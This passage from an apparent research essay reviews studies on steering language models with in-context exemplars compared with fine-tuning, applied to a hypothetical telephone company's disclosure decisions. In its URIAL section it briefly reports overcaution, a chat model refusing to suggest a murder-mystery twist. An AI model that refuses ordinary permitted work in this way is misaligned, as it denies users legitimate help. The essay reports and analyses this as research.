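*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) offers some evidence of how a model treats precedent. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had designed for a study of human judges. To measure the effects of sympathy and precedent separately, they used four versions of the case. The defendant was portrayed either sympathetically or unsympathetically, and the lower court's decision either agreed with precedent or departed from it.

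Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The 31 US federal judges in the earlier study showed the opposite pattern, while law students responded much as GPT-4o did. Posner and Saran also tried to make the model decide more like the judges. According to their online summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), they asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and told it to consider sympathy. It acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

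They count this against the model. They argue, in a passage that Norton and Rapoport quote in *Cyber-U*, that human judges can depart from rules that would produce bad outcomes, and that this apparent weakness is a strength. They add that GPT-4o must be a worse judge than the professionals unless students are also better judges than the professionals. This assumes that experience explains the difference between the judges and the students, and that the judges' sympathy improved their decisions. An operator who wants consistent disclosure decisions might prefer the students' pattern.

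The experiment is encouraging but indirect evidence for steering with exemplars. A precedent in the prompt changed the model's decision without any training. However, the materials presented it as legal authority in an appeal, and GPT-4o had probably learned from legal texts how courts treat such authority. A list of a telephone company's past decisions does not have that status. According to the summary, the attempts to increase the influence of sympathy relied on instructions. A set of past rulings in which judges had given weight to sympathy might have worked better, and would have tested more directly whether cases convey judgement that rules leave out. The study also used a single legal dispute and a model from 2024.

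### Conflict, authority and binding force

Past cases can conflict. Suppose a second clerk at the telephone company withholds a call log from a caller who has proved her identity, needs the log urgently, is using an unknown device and has been a customer for 20 years. Her 20 years as a customer made her case for release stronger than the first caller's. Now a request arrives with exactly the same factors as the first case. The first decision requires release, but the second requires refusal because the new caller has a weaker case than someone the company refused. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) describes a similar conflict, in which two precedents require opposite outcomes in a third case.

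When past decisions conflict, lower courts follow higher ones, and a court can replace its own earlier test, as the US Supreme Court did in 1969 when it adopted a stricter standard for punishing speech that might cause lawless action. An operator could likewise record who made each decision and when, and remove cases that a later policy has replaced. Software could compare the factor lists and flag contradictions before the cases go into a prompt. Without such measures, the two clerks' decisions could cancel each other out and leave the model to decide as it would have without them.

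Even a case bank with no conflicts can govern few new cases. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) considers an area of law with 26 factors, which allow about 67 million combinations. Under the result model, a court can almost always find a difference that lets it avoid following a precedent, and the reason model only partly solves this problem. The paper proposes dividing each case into issues and applying precedents to each issue separately. Each issue then has at most five elements, so at most 32 cases would settle it, and fewer than 150 would settle the whole area. The telephone company could similarly decide "has the caller proved her identity?" separately from "may this person see this record?".

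Somebody must also choose the factors and decide the cases. Caputo objects that Feng and colleagues let experts determine which differences matter before the public has any say, so groups not represented among those experts can't add a difference that matters to them. He would have members of the public choose principles, let a model generate cases that test them, and ask people who hold different principles to judge those cases. Where they agree on an outcome, later decisions would treat the case as settled. This involves more people, but someone still has to invite them and settle the cases on which they disagree. Feng and colleagues' method would let different communities keep different repositories of cases, which avoids forcing one answer on everyone but leaves open which repository applies when members of two communities have a dispute.

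The hardest objection to using exemplars in a prompt is that nothing makes a model treat them as binding. Judges sometimes have to follow decisions they think are wrong. Cynthia Norton, a US bankruptcy judge, told Rapoport that if the law compels a bad result, she will follow it ("hold my nose and do it") and perhaps urge the higher court to reconsider. Under the log-odds formula, a single exemplar may barely change a model's decision, although one precedent on point could settle the matter in court. Repeating the same decision ten times in the prompt may influence the model more, though repetition adds nothing to a precedent's legal force. Caputo accepts that nobody can fully predict how a model will extrapolate from a case repository.

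One reply is to tell the model that the cases are binding. This would bring the prompt closer to Posner and Saran's appeal, but the result would then depend on the instruction as well as the cases. Another reply is to enforce precedent outside the model. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* aims to check whether a machine-learning classifier's predictions are consistent with past cases. The telephone company could run a similar check on every decision and send violations to a member of staff. The check would be reliable only if the factor lists were correct. If the same model compiled them and overlooked the word "husband's", the check would approve the release.

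## Controlled learning tests: the same examples in the prompt and in training

Experiments can measure what a model learns from past cases. The cleanest ones use invented material, which the model can't have seen before, and compare what it learns from the same examples in its prompt and through fine-tuning. Before making these comparisons, researchers tried to find out which part of an example in the prompt affects the model's answers. An example shows a layout, a range of possible answers, and a rule that connects situations to answers, and a model could learn the first two without the rule. Two results from 2022 and 2023 still frame this question, though the models tested are now outdated.

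### Random and flipped labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave six models 16 examples of each task, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence or spotting hate speech. They then replaced the answer (the label) in every example with one drawn at random. Over 26 datasets, this usually lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 for classification and 1.7 for multiple-choice questions.

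Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the example sentences with unrelated text lowered them by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups, and using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. With only the sentences or only the labels in the prompt, the models did about as well as with no examples, or worse. Min and colleagues concluded that the models took the format, the kind of text and the range of answers from the examples, and relied on earlier training for the rule. If that held for the telephone company, the model would take from the company's three cases that a request ends in "release" or "withhold", but would choose between them based on its earlier training. The company would notice only if its policy differed from what the model would have done without the examples.

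Random labels are a mild test, however, because about half of them are right when there are two possible answers. Under the log-odds formula, the right and wrong labels largely cancel out and leave the prior, which worked well here because the models could already identify favourable reviews. There were also exceptions to the average, such as GPT-J's loss of nearly 14 points on a set of financial news.

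In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023) ran a harsher test by flipping every label in the prompt, with 16 examples per label. They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the flipped rule would score below 50%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 dropped from 90.3% to 22.5%, and it would have scored 9.7% if it had followed the flipped rule perfectly. Small models' scores changed little, and even the largest of the original GPT-3 models fell only to the level of guessing.

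The researchers also tried meaningless labels, such as "foo" for negative and "bar" for positive. Large models lost little accuracy. The labels no longer revealed the rule, so the models must have learned it from the examples. The table applies these changes to the telephone company's case about the husband without authorisation.

| Label on the husband's request | What the set of examples still shows |
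|---|---|
| "Withhold", as decided | Format, range of answers and the company's rule |
| Drawn at random, as in every other case | Format and range of answers |
| "Release", with every other label flipped too | Format, range of answers and the opposite rule |
| "Foo", as for every refusal | Format and the company's rule under new names |

Flan-PaLM-8B, which Google had fine-tuned to follow instructions, scored 9.6 points higher with meaningless labels than its base model, PaLM-8B. But with flipped labels, no Flan-PaLM model scored below guessing, while base PaLM models scored as low as 31%. Wei and colleagues infer that instruction tuning strengthens a model's reliance on the usual meaning of words more than its ability to learn a new rule. An assistant may therefore learn an unfamiliar filing code from a few examples more easily than a policy that reverses its normal behavior.

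Later results don't fit a simple rule about model size. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), every model, including two with little more than a billion weights, learned flipped labels on tasks such as classifying hateful posts. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that small models cannot flip their labels. On two sets of film reviews, 51.6% and 52.6% of their answers matched the flipped labels, about what random guessing would give. The paper also reports a "semantic override rate" of zero, but the rate had to be zero because it counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible when there are two labels and every one is flipped.

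Most models do have more trouble learning from examples that contradict their prior. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that performance was usually significantly worse with flipped labels than with normal ones, and Bigelow and colleagues' model needed many more examples to learn swapped sentiment labels than to adopt a persona. Training can help, as in one test from *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) where a model had to say "No" when a series of steps led back to the starting point and "Yes" when it didn't. Examples in the prompt did badly on their own, while fine-tuning worked much better, especially when the fine-tuned model also had examples in its prompt.

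### Invented facts in the prompt and in training

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They either put a set of invented facts in the prompt or fine-tuned the model on those facts and left them out of the prompt. Most of the questions required the model to reverse a fact or combine it with another.

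| Material | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3,600 sentences about fictional celebrities | Pick the name that fits a description, from four options, after seeing the name first | Prompt nearly perfect; fine-tuning near zero |
| 100 comparisons in invented words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" | Choose between the correct reversal and its opposite | Prompt better, by a smaller margin |
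| 69 syllogisms in invented words | Choose the conclusion from six statements | Prompt much better; fine-tuning above chance |
| 2,200 short articles on 110 categories of animals and objects, with invented words for real ones | Reversals, syllogisms and inferences about a category known only by its parent category | Prompt better on the first two; almost no gain on the third |

Guessing would have scored 25% on the celebrity test, so a result near zero means that fine-tuning taught the model something wrong. The training set also contained other celebrities, whose names sometimes came after their descriptions. When the fine-tuned model had to complete a description with a name, it always chose one that it had seen after a description in training.

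A model may need this kind of inference to decide what to disclose. Suppose the company's material includes a rule that nobody acting for a landlord may see a tenant's address and, elsewhere, the fact that Harrow & Finch manages flats for landlords. The model has to combine the two to refuse a caller from Harrow & Finch who asks for a tenant's address. The syllogism results suggest that it would do so more reliably with both statements in the prompt than after fine-tuning on them.

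Fine-tuning did as well or better in some conditions. With the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, fine-tuning worked better than examples in the prompt on some tests, including the syllogisms about categories. It also produced some correct reversals on the articles, though examples in the prompt still did better there. Other facts may have led to the same answer. For example, a model trained on "birds include eagles" might connect eagles with birds because it has also learned that eagles have wings. In a further test, the model had to apply an invented procedure similar to finding a derivative in calculus. With few examples, putting them in the prompt generally worked better, but adding more barely changed the result, while fine-tuning kept improving with more examples.

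Changing the training data improved fine-tuning the most. Lampinen and colleagues put the facts in a model's prompt, had the model write rephrasings and consequences of them, and added these to the training set. Fine-tuning then did nearly as well as prompting on the celebrity reversals and often better on the articles. The original facts already implied these consequences, so plain fine-tuning seems to have failed because the model didn't derive them during training.

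The study has limits that make the size of the gap less certain. It tested only one family of models. Longer prompts caused interference, so for the largest datasets the prompt held only an eighth of the documents, though many facts appeared in more than one. Unfamiliar words may also have affected the results, since performance with the facts in the prompt fell considerably when the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense.

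### The same comparison with an artificial grammar

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, found an advantage for fine-tuning instead. They used a formal language, which is a set of strings that follow exact rules. In one of their grammars, one block can be "6 5" or "6 4 5", another can be "3 1" or "1 2 3", and a third can be "9 8 7" or "8 7". Other rules set the order of the blocks and allow, for example, "6 5 3 1 9 8 7". Changing the last 7 to an 8 breaks the rules, because every 8 must be followed by a 7.

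The researchers gave 18 open base models between 1 and 1,024 example strings, either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, with no instructions. They then compared the probabilities each model gave to new correct strings and to strings with a single error. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen correct string gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen faulty one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This makes the two methods comparable even if one raises the probability of every string.

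All the models passed 0.99 with enough fine-tuning, for instance on 512 strings. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, model family averages ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral. Fine-tuning was also better in most models when both methods had the same number of strings, though prompting came close in Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B.

The advantage disappeared when Ghosh and colleagues tested the models on languages that differed from the one in the examples by one to five grammar rules. Both methods did well only when a single rule had changed. On an ordinary-language dataset, fine-tuning was ahead on new material too. The researchers distrust that comparison because the models may have seen the data before and because the "new" material is not clearly separated from the old.

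### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the disagreement may come from what each study treats as new. Lampinen and colleagues asked new questions about facts the model had been given, so the prompt contained everything needed for the answer. A string from an altered grammar depends on a rule that appears in none of the examples. Neither prompting nor training can recover that rule from the examples, so it isn't surprising that they tie. When the new strings followed the same rules as the old ones, the task was closer to recognising familiar patterns, which repeated training is good at.

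The models differed too. Ghosh and colleagues used base models with at most 13 billion weights, and Lampinen and colleagues' results with Flash-8B suggest that smaller models make less use of a prompt. Ghosh and colleagues expect fine-tuning to keep its lead in larger models, but it may not. In their data, a larger model sometimes learned better from examples in the prompt but gained little from fine-tuning, which was already close to perfect.

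Familiar material also seems to help learning from the prompt more than it helps training. When Ghosh and colleagues kept the grammar but wrote the strings in tokens that were very rare in Qwen-2.5-7B's pre-training data, learning from the prompt gave its worst results, while fine-tuning was less affected. This resembles the drop that Lampinen and colleagues saw with nonsense names. Neither team varied all these differences one at a time, so it is unknown how much each contributes.

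Ghosh and colleagues add that many earlier comparisons were unfair to one method. Some gave the two methods different numbers of examples or used models of different sizes, and one fine-tuned for only one pass through the data. For the telephone company, the two results together suggest fine-tuning for a large volume of similar requests, and putting examples in the prompt for requests that require combining statements in its policy. Both are reasonable guesses that still need to be tested on disclosure.

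### Training a model to use its examples

A developer can also combine the methods by fine-tuning a model on prompts that already contain examples. *Contrast Matters* (Malu, Malu and colleagues, 2026) found that the result depends on how the developer chooses those examples. In the main tests, four open models translated English into four languages on two test sets, giving 32 combinations. The paper also tested writing database queries and turning requests in several languages into a formal representation.

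Models trained with randomly chosen examples later gained little from a closely related example in the prompt. On requests with such an example, they did worse than models fine-tuned without any examples. Random examples are seldom useful for the request beside them, so this training does little to teach a model to use its prompt. This may also explain an odd result from Min and colleagues, in which MetaICL, a version of GPT-2 trained with randomly chosen examples, lost less than one point when they randomised the labels.

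Choosing the most similar examples during training caused the opposite problem. The models did well when the prompt contained a close match, but in most settings they were weaker when it didn't, and they copied more. One model, asked to translate a sentence about the Iraq Study Group into Tamil, copied word for word the translation of another sentence in its prompt, about a fire at Abu Ghraib prison. The English sentences had only "Iraq" in common. A disclosure assistant that copies like this might release an invoice to a caller who had failed the security question, because an invoice was released in a stored case. Agents that reuse their own stored decisions face a similar risk.

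Malu and colleagues measured copying by moving the answers in the prompt to the wrong examples and checking whether the model reproduced an answer that belonged to an unrelated example. They call this a stress test because no real prompt looks like that, so its scores don't show how often the model copies in normal use.

Their remedy is to vary how closely the examples resemble the request:

1. For half of the training items, choose all the examples at random.
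2. For a quarter, choose the most similar examples available.
3. For the remaining quarter, choose one example with a preference for similar ones and the rest at random.
4. In a tenth of the items from the first two groups, replace one example with a paraphrase of the request and its correct answer.

The mixture rewards the model for using relevant examples and ignoring irrelevant ones. It was competitive or better at every level of similarity. Removing the paraphrases lowered accuracy on requests with a very close match, and removing the similar examples from the data lowered it at medium similarity. The third step has less support, because in a direct comparison the full method without paraphrases did no better than a simple mixture of all-random and all-similar prompts. Malu and colleagues suggest that the similar examples from the data already varied enough in similarity to provide the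 contrast.

The experiments used at most five examples per prompt and didn't test classification or dialogue. Copying would be harder to detect in a classification task like disclosure. A copied translation about a prison fire is obviously wrong, but a copied "release" looks the same as one the model reached by comparing the facts.

### How varied the training tasks must be

A model's ability to use examples of an unfamiliar rule depends partly on the rules it met in training. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, studied this in small transformers that predicted a number from ten others:

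y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀x₁₀

Each list of weights w is a separate task. The model sees up to 50 examples of x and y and has to work out w from them to predict the next y. If w always has length 1, every task is a point on the surface of a ten-dimensional sphere, and the angle between two points measures how different the tasks are. The researchers trained each model on tasks within a certain angle of a fixed point and tested it on tasks from all over the sphere.

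When the training angle was below about 120 degrees, the models did well on new tasks inside the training region and worse outside it. Above 120 degrees, they did about equally well everywhere, including on tasks almost opposite the centre of the region. The switch came at about 135 degrees when the researchers added noise to the examples or changed the output to one of two classes. Adding layers to the network made no difference.

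The number and variety of training tasks also mattered. Models trained on few tasks fitted those tasks but couldn't learn others from examples. Models trained on many similar tasks could learn new tasks of the same kind, but only models trained on many varied tasks could learn from examples across the whole sphere.

These results complicate the Bayesian account. An ideal Bayesian predictor that knew the training region would never settle on a task outside it. Transformers trained on regions of 45 degrees or more did better than this predictor on distant tasks, though a 45-degree region covers less than 1% of a ten-dimensional sphere. Good performance everywhere required a region of about 120 degrees, which covers about 94% of the sphere. In three dimensions, the switch to good performance everywhere came at about the same angle, where the region covers 75% of the sphere.

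Goddard and colleagues also point to shifts that transformers failed to handle in other studies, such as a change in the kind of inputs, or test tasks at right angles to every training task. Operators mostly can't control how varied the training was, because the developer has already decided that. A model trained on many disclosure policies might learn a new one from a few cases, while a model trained only on strict policies might treat any set of cases as another strict policy. Nobody has measured the angle between two disclosure policies, so an operator can't use the 120-degree threshold to work out which of these models they have.

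### What these tasks leave out of a decision about values

Researchers fix the answers to artificial tasks in advance, so a program can check, for example, whether a string follows a grammar. People who agree on all the facts may still disagree about whether a company should tell a worried mother that her adult son has changed his number, so no program can check the answer. A score on such a question measures agreement with whoever wrote the answers, and someone has to defend the answers they chose.

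Another difference is that a syllogism's two premises settle its conclusion, so no further fact can weaken it. In the mother's case, her worry is a reason to disclose and her son's privacy is a reason not to, and learning that he moved to get away from her would change the answer. A model could draw every inference in Lampinen and colleagues' tests correctly and still give these considerations the wrong weight.

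Researchers use invented words to keep the model's earlier knowledge out of the test, which is another drawback here because decisions about values depend heavily on what training has already taught the model to do or refuse. Tests with flipped labels are closer to such decisions because their examples contradict what the model has learned, but calling a good review "negative" only breaks a convention about words. Releasing a hidden address conflicts with a tendency that post-training may have deliberately strengthened, and renaming the decision "foo" wouldn't remove the harm that the model has learned to associate with it.

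The tests also usually count every error equally. For the telephone company, an unnecessary refusal may make a customer call again, while a wrongful release may give a customer's address to a violent former partner. A set of examples that raises accuracy from 90% to 95% could still make the assistant worse if the remaining errors are mostly wrongful releases.

Failure on an artificial task is also hard to interpret. Models made better use of a prompt when it contained plausible names instead of nonsense words, so a model that fails with "femp" and "glon" might still handle cases about landlords and tenants well. To find out, researchers would have to put real decisions in a model's prompt, fine-tune another copy of the model on the same decisions, and have the people who made those decisions judge both copies' answers to new cases.

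## Benchmark comparisons: aligning untuned models with a few examples

Other researchers have tested exemplars on the everyday questions people ask chatbots, by comparing a base model with a few exemplars in its prompt to a post-trained model. An answer can look good and still contain the wrong decision, so matching scores don't show that the exemplars have replaced post-training.

### The URIAL prompt

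This line of work grew quickly from December 2023, when *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* introduced URIAL. The method's prompt is 1,011 tokens long. It opens with a system prompt, standing instructions that tell the model to be helpful, honest and safe and let it decline controversial requests. Three example questions with answers follow. One user asks for common types of renewable energy, another asks how a detective can get a confession without violating the suspect's rights, and the third asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money. In the answer to the third, the assistant declines, sympathises and suggests talking to someone trustworthy or reporting the theft.

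The researchers wrote the answers in the style of ChatGPT. Each opens with a greeting and closes with a friendly remark or a warning, and the longer ones use numbered lists. Only the torture example includes a refusal.

### Where post-training changes the output

The researchers chose this style after measuring where post-training changes what a model writes. They had a post-trained model answer 1,000 requests, always taking its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the request and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the post-trained model's token. The base version of Llama-2-7b ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. In three pairs of models, 5 to 8% of tokens fell outside the top three. Many of these were words such as "However", "cannot" and "sorry", and the differences were largest near the start of an answer.

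They took this as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis from *LIMA* (2023). The hypothesis is that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, and alignment only teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to align it. *LIMA* fine-tuned a model on just 1,000 examples.

Two models can make opposite decisions even if they disagree on few tokens, though. Suppose the post-trained model answers the landlord's employee in 40 tokens that begin "I'm sorry, but I cannot", while the base model would have begun "Sure, the address is". The two might disagree at only two positions, or 5%, because after that the base model is continuing a refusal that the post-trained model started. They would agree on 95% of the tokens, even though only the base model would have released the address. The URIAL researchers class words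 of refusal, like greetings, as matters of style.

Later work supports parts of the hypothesis. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) reports that improvements in style level off after about 100 fine-tuning examples, while reasoning keeps improving with more. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) found that superficial changes were enough for safety but not for mathematics or truthful answers. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues that terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities" are too vague to test, and instead measures how long a program must be to get a given performance out of a model. It found that post-trained versions of two open models needed far shorter programs than the pre-trained versions.

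Even if the hypothesis is true, we can learn little from it about decisions. A base model can already write both a release and a refusal, and the telephone company needs to know which one it will write.

### Scores on 1,000 requests

To compare URIAL with post-training, the researchers assembled 1,000 requests from existing datasets. GPT-4 rated the answers to 800 ordinary requests from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and engagement. ChatGPT rated the safety of the answers to 200 harmful requests on the same scale. The average in the table covers all six ratings.

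| Model | Average | Safety on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b, no exemplars | 2.90 | 1.57 |
| Llama-2-7b, retrieved exemplars | 3.72 | 2.17 |
| Llama-2-7b, URIAL | 4.33 | 4.29 |
| Llama-2-7b, URIAL with eight exemplars | 4.37 | 4.97 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat (post-trained) | 4.47 | 5.00 |
| Mistral-7b, URIAL | 4.63 | 4.92 |
| Mistral-7b-Instruct (post-trained) | 4.44 | 4.75 |
| Llama-2-70b, URIAL with one exemplar | 4.62 | 4.88 |
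| Llama-2-70b, URIAL | 4.74 | 4.96 |
| Llama-2-70b-chat (post-trained) | 4.67 | 5.00 |

On average, URIAL scored higher than post-training with the two stronger base models and lower with Llama-2-7b. Human judges saw smaller differences when they compared 100 pairs of answers from the Mistral models. They called 71% of the pairs ties, preferred URIAL in 20%, and preferred Mistral-7b-Instruct in 9%.

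The harmful requests come closest to testing a decision, and the effect on them was large. But the system prompt also tells the model to avoid harmful content, so the exemplars can't account for the whole effect. With one exemplar, the question about renewable energy, Llama-2-70b still scored 4.88 for safety. Adding the other two, including the refusal, raised this by only 0.08. The instructions may therefore have caused most of the effect in that model, though the researchers didn't test them without exemplars.

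An average can also hide serious failures. Llama-2-7b's score of 4.29 could mean that most answers had small flaws, or that about 35 of the 200 were as unsafe as possible and the rest were perfect. The difference matters a lot to a company that holds private addresses.

The safety rating also does not detect needless refusals, because a model that refuses everything gets the top score. Llama-2-70b-chat scored 5.00 but refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery, while the base model prompted with URIAL suggested ten twists.

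An operator can use chat benchmarks like this one to check whether examples make a base model clear, relevant and unlikely to help with obviously harmful requests, but not whether it follows a particular policy, because the judge isn't given the policy. A polite, well-organised answer that gives the landlord's employee the address might score highly for helpfulness and clarity. To test the model's decisions, the company would have to supply the approved outcome for each request.

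### A second benchmark and newer models

URIAL's advantage mostly disappeared on an established benchmark. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) compared nine base models using URIAL with their post-trained versions on MT-Bench. The benchmark has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and a GPT-4 judge scores the answers from 1 to 10. The table shows five of the nine pairs.

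| Model | First answer: URIAL | First answer: post-trained | Follow-up: URIAL | Follow-up: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL won on the first answer only with Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, both of which its creators had used, and it lost on every follow-up. The follow-up losses may be because all its examples are single exchanges. When Zhao and colleagues extended them to two exchanges, Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44. The telephone company's cases likewise show how to answer a first request, but not what to do when a caller who has been refused the address asks for just the postcode.

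Part of URIAL's success came from its decoding settings, which control how software picks each token from the model's probabilities. URIAL always takes the most probable token and penalises repetition. With these settings and no exemplars, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 for first answers, against 7.00 with the full URIAL prompt. The post-trained version did well under almost any settings. A comparison that changed the settings and added exemplars at the same time would have overstated the exemplars' effect.

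Zhao and colleagues added examples to the prompt, drawn at random from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 high-quality questions and answers. Scores for first answers rose until the prompt held somewhere between 10 and 30 examples, then levelled off, and Llama-3.1-8B got slightly worse beyond 100. Scores for follow-up answers fell as the researchers added more of these single exchanges. They suspect that the model picks up the style of the answers but gets too weak a signal to learn much more from a long list. Fine-tuning models on the same data improved follow-up scores.

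Choosing examples carefully worked better than adding many. The researchers tried each of 100 SkillMix examples as a fourth example in the URIAL prompt, kept the one with the best benchmark score, and repeated the search to add a fifth and a sixth. The fourth example raised Llama-3.1-8B's first-answer score from 6.95 to 7.61, and the next two raised it to 7.81, still below the post-trained model's 8.27. For Mistral-7B-v0.2, the fourth example added half a point, and the fifth and sixth added nothing.

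Because this search used MT-Bench to pick the exemplars, the scores could be high partly because the exemplars suit its 80 questions. On a different benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0, one added exemplar raised Llama-3.1-8B's win rate from 7.3% to 8.6% but lowered Mistral's from 8.2% to 7.5%. A company that selects cases by trial should set aside some requests for a final test.

Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.95 with URIAL's three exemplars, 6.83 with only their answers, and 6.25 with no exemplars. This indicates that most of the benefit came from seeing what an answer looks like. For a disclosure policy, the equivalent would be a list of decisions ("release, withhold, release") without the requests, which would teach the model nothing about when to release a record.

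However, the score fell from 7.81 to 2.13 when the researchers moved each answer in a set of six exemplars to the next question, so that every question had the wrong answer. The model evidently uses the link between question and answer, at least enough to copy a mismatch. In Min and colleagues' classification tests, by contrast, random labels had only a small effect.

### Exemplars with rejected attempts

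Ordinary exemplars show a model what to do but not which of its own habits to drop. Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning (TICL) adds the model's failed attempts to the prompt. Cho, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning*, used it to imitate 20 student and newspaper writers, with seven texts from each as exemplars:

1. Set one text aside and have the model write its own version, with some of the other texts in the prompt.
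2. Have the model compare its version with the real one and explain the differences in style.
3. If the version falls short, attach it to that exemplar as a bad example, together with the explanation.
4. Repeat for every text over four rounds, and keep the prompt that does best on two further texts.

GPT-4o then judged whether the model's text or the writer's own was closer in style to five of the writer's other texts. A win rate of 50% means the judge can't tell them apart. For the students' emails and essays, TICL raised Claude 3 Sonnet's win rate from 43.5% with ordinary exemplars to 54.5%, and GPT-4o's from 21% to 31%. Asking the model to analyse the style before writing did no better than ordinary exemplars in most tests, and OPRO, which rewrites the instructions automatically, did far worse. TICL also beat DITTO, a method that fine-tunes the smaller Mistral 7B on each writer, in 53%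 to 91.5% of comparisons.

The explanations mattered most. Without them, Claude's win rate fell to 46%, which removed 77% of the gain over ordinary exemplars. The rejected attempts also had to come from the model being prompted, since GPT-4o did worse with the prompt built from Claude's mistakes than with ordinary exemplars. Smaller models tended to copy the bad examples, which would be a serious risk if a case bank included wrongful releases labelled as mistakes.

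These results concern only style, and Cho and colleagues selected writers whose style the judge could identify reliably. In one of their examples, a student argues that school officials didn't invade anyone's privacy when they acted on a threat posted online. The answers produced with ordinary exemplars and with TICL both reach the student's conclusion, and TICL's is better only because it sounds more like the student. The company could still try the method on decisions by storing a mistaken release with the note "wrong, because the file holds no authorisation from her". The note would identify the fact that matters, as the stated reasons do in Horty's reason model.

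### Exemplars as a way to score answers

Exemplars can also help choose between answers that a model has already written. Song, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *ICDPO*, had a base model write three answers with two exemplars in its prompt. Let E be the exemplars, x the request and y an answer. Each answer's score is:

score = log [P(y | E, x) / P(y | x)]

The method, In-Context Direct Preference Optimization, keeps the answer with the highest score, which is the one whose probability the exemplars raised by the largest factor. An answer therefore doesn't score higher just because it was already likely. Suppose the telephone cases raise the probability of "withhold" from 0.55 to 0.92, a factor of 1.7, and that of "ask a supervisor" from 0.001 to 0.01, a factor of 10. If the model happened to generate both, the method would choose "ask a supervisor", even though its probability is still only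 0.01. A stronger version replaces P(y | x) with the answer's probability after exemplars that people had rejected.

For most tests, Song and colleagues took the example answers from Llama-2-7b-chat. A separate reward model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, scored the results on an open-ended scale. The table gives the scores for the base model Llama-2-7B.

| Method | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Average |
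|---|---|---|---|
| No exemplars | 6 | −68 | −31 |
| Best of several answers, chosen with the chat model's probabilities | 3 | −49 | −23 |
| Fine-tuning on the chat model's answers | 73 | 42 | 58 |
| Exemplars only | 97 | 17 | 57 |
| ICDPO | 97 | 27 | 62 |
| ICDPO with rejected exemplars and retrieval | 101 | 38 | 70 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat itself | 106 | 61 | 84 |

Two examples made Llama-2-7B more harmless than fine-tuning did, and the scoring step then improved only its helpfulness. Song and colleagues suggest that a harmless answer may need only a change of style, while a helpful one needs content. That would also fit URIAL's safety scores, but scores from reward models and chat judges may reflect a cautious tone as much as the decision itself. The fine-tuning trained only a small number of added weights, yet it beat ICDPO in some settings. With Mistral-7B and answers from GPT-3.5-turbo,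 for example, it averaged 76, against 66 for the strongest version of ICDPO. The experiments covered only models with about 7 billion weights and never varied the number of examples.

### Whether reasoning models still benefit

Many newer models write out long reasoning before they answer, and exemplars may help them less. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which introduces one such model, reports that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades its performance" and advises users to describe the problem and the output format without exemplars. The paper gives no figures for the loss and doesn't list the tasks where it occurred.

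At least one result contradicts them. *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025) had the same model sort Amazon reviews into five levels of sentiment, and the model's accuracy rose from 76.8% without examples to 91.3% with 30. The model can't determine by reasoning alone where one level ends and the next begins, because that depends on how the people who labelled the reviews drew the line. A mathematics problem, by contrast, contains everything needed to solve it. Disclosure decisions resemble the reviews, since the model can't deduce whether the company counts a text message as written consent.

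Examples in the prompt seem to help much less than they used to on problems that a model can reason out. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that worked solutions didn't improve the reasoning of recent models such as the Qwen2.5 series, and mainly showed them how to format the answer. Weaker models still improved, probably because the solutions included steps those models couldn't work out themselves.

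Written reasoning may also weaken the effect of examples by separating them from the answer. *The Curse of CoT* (2025) tested this by moving the model's reasoning before the examples, so that the answer followed them directly, and performance improved substantially. A reasoning model can write thousands of tokens between the last case and its decision, so the company might do better to repeat the relevant case near the end, though none of these studies tested that.

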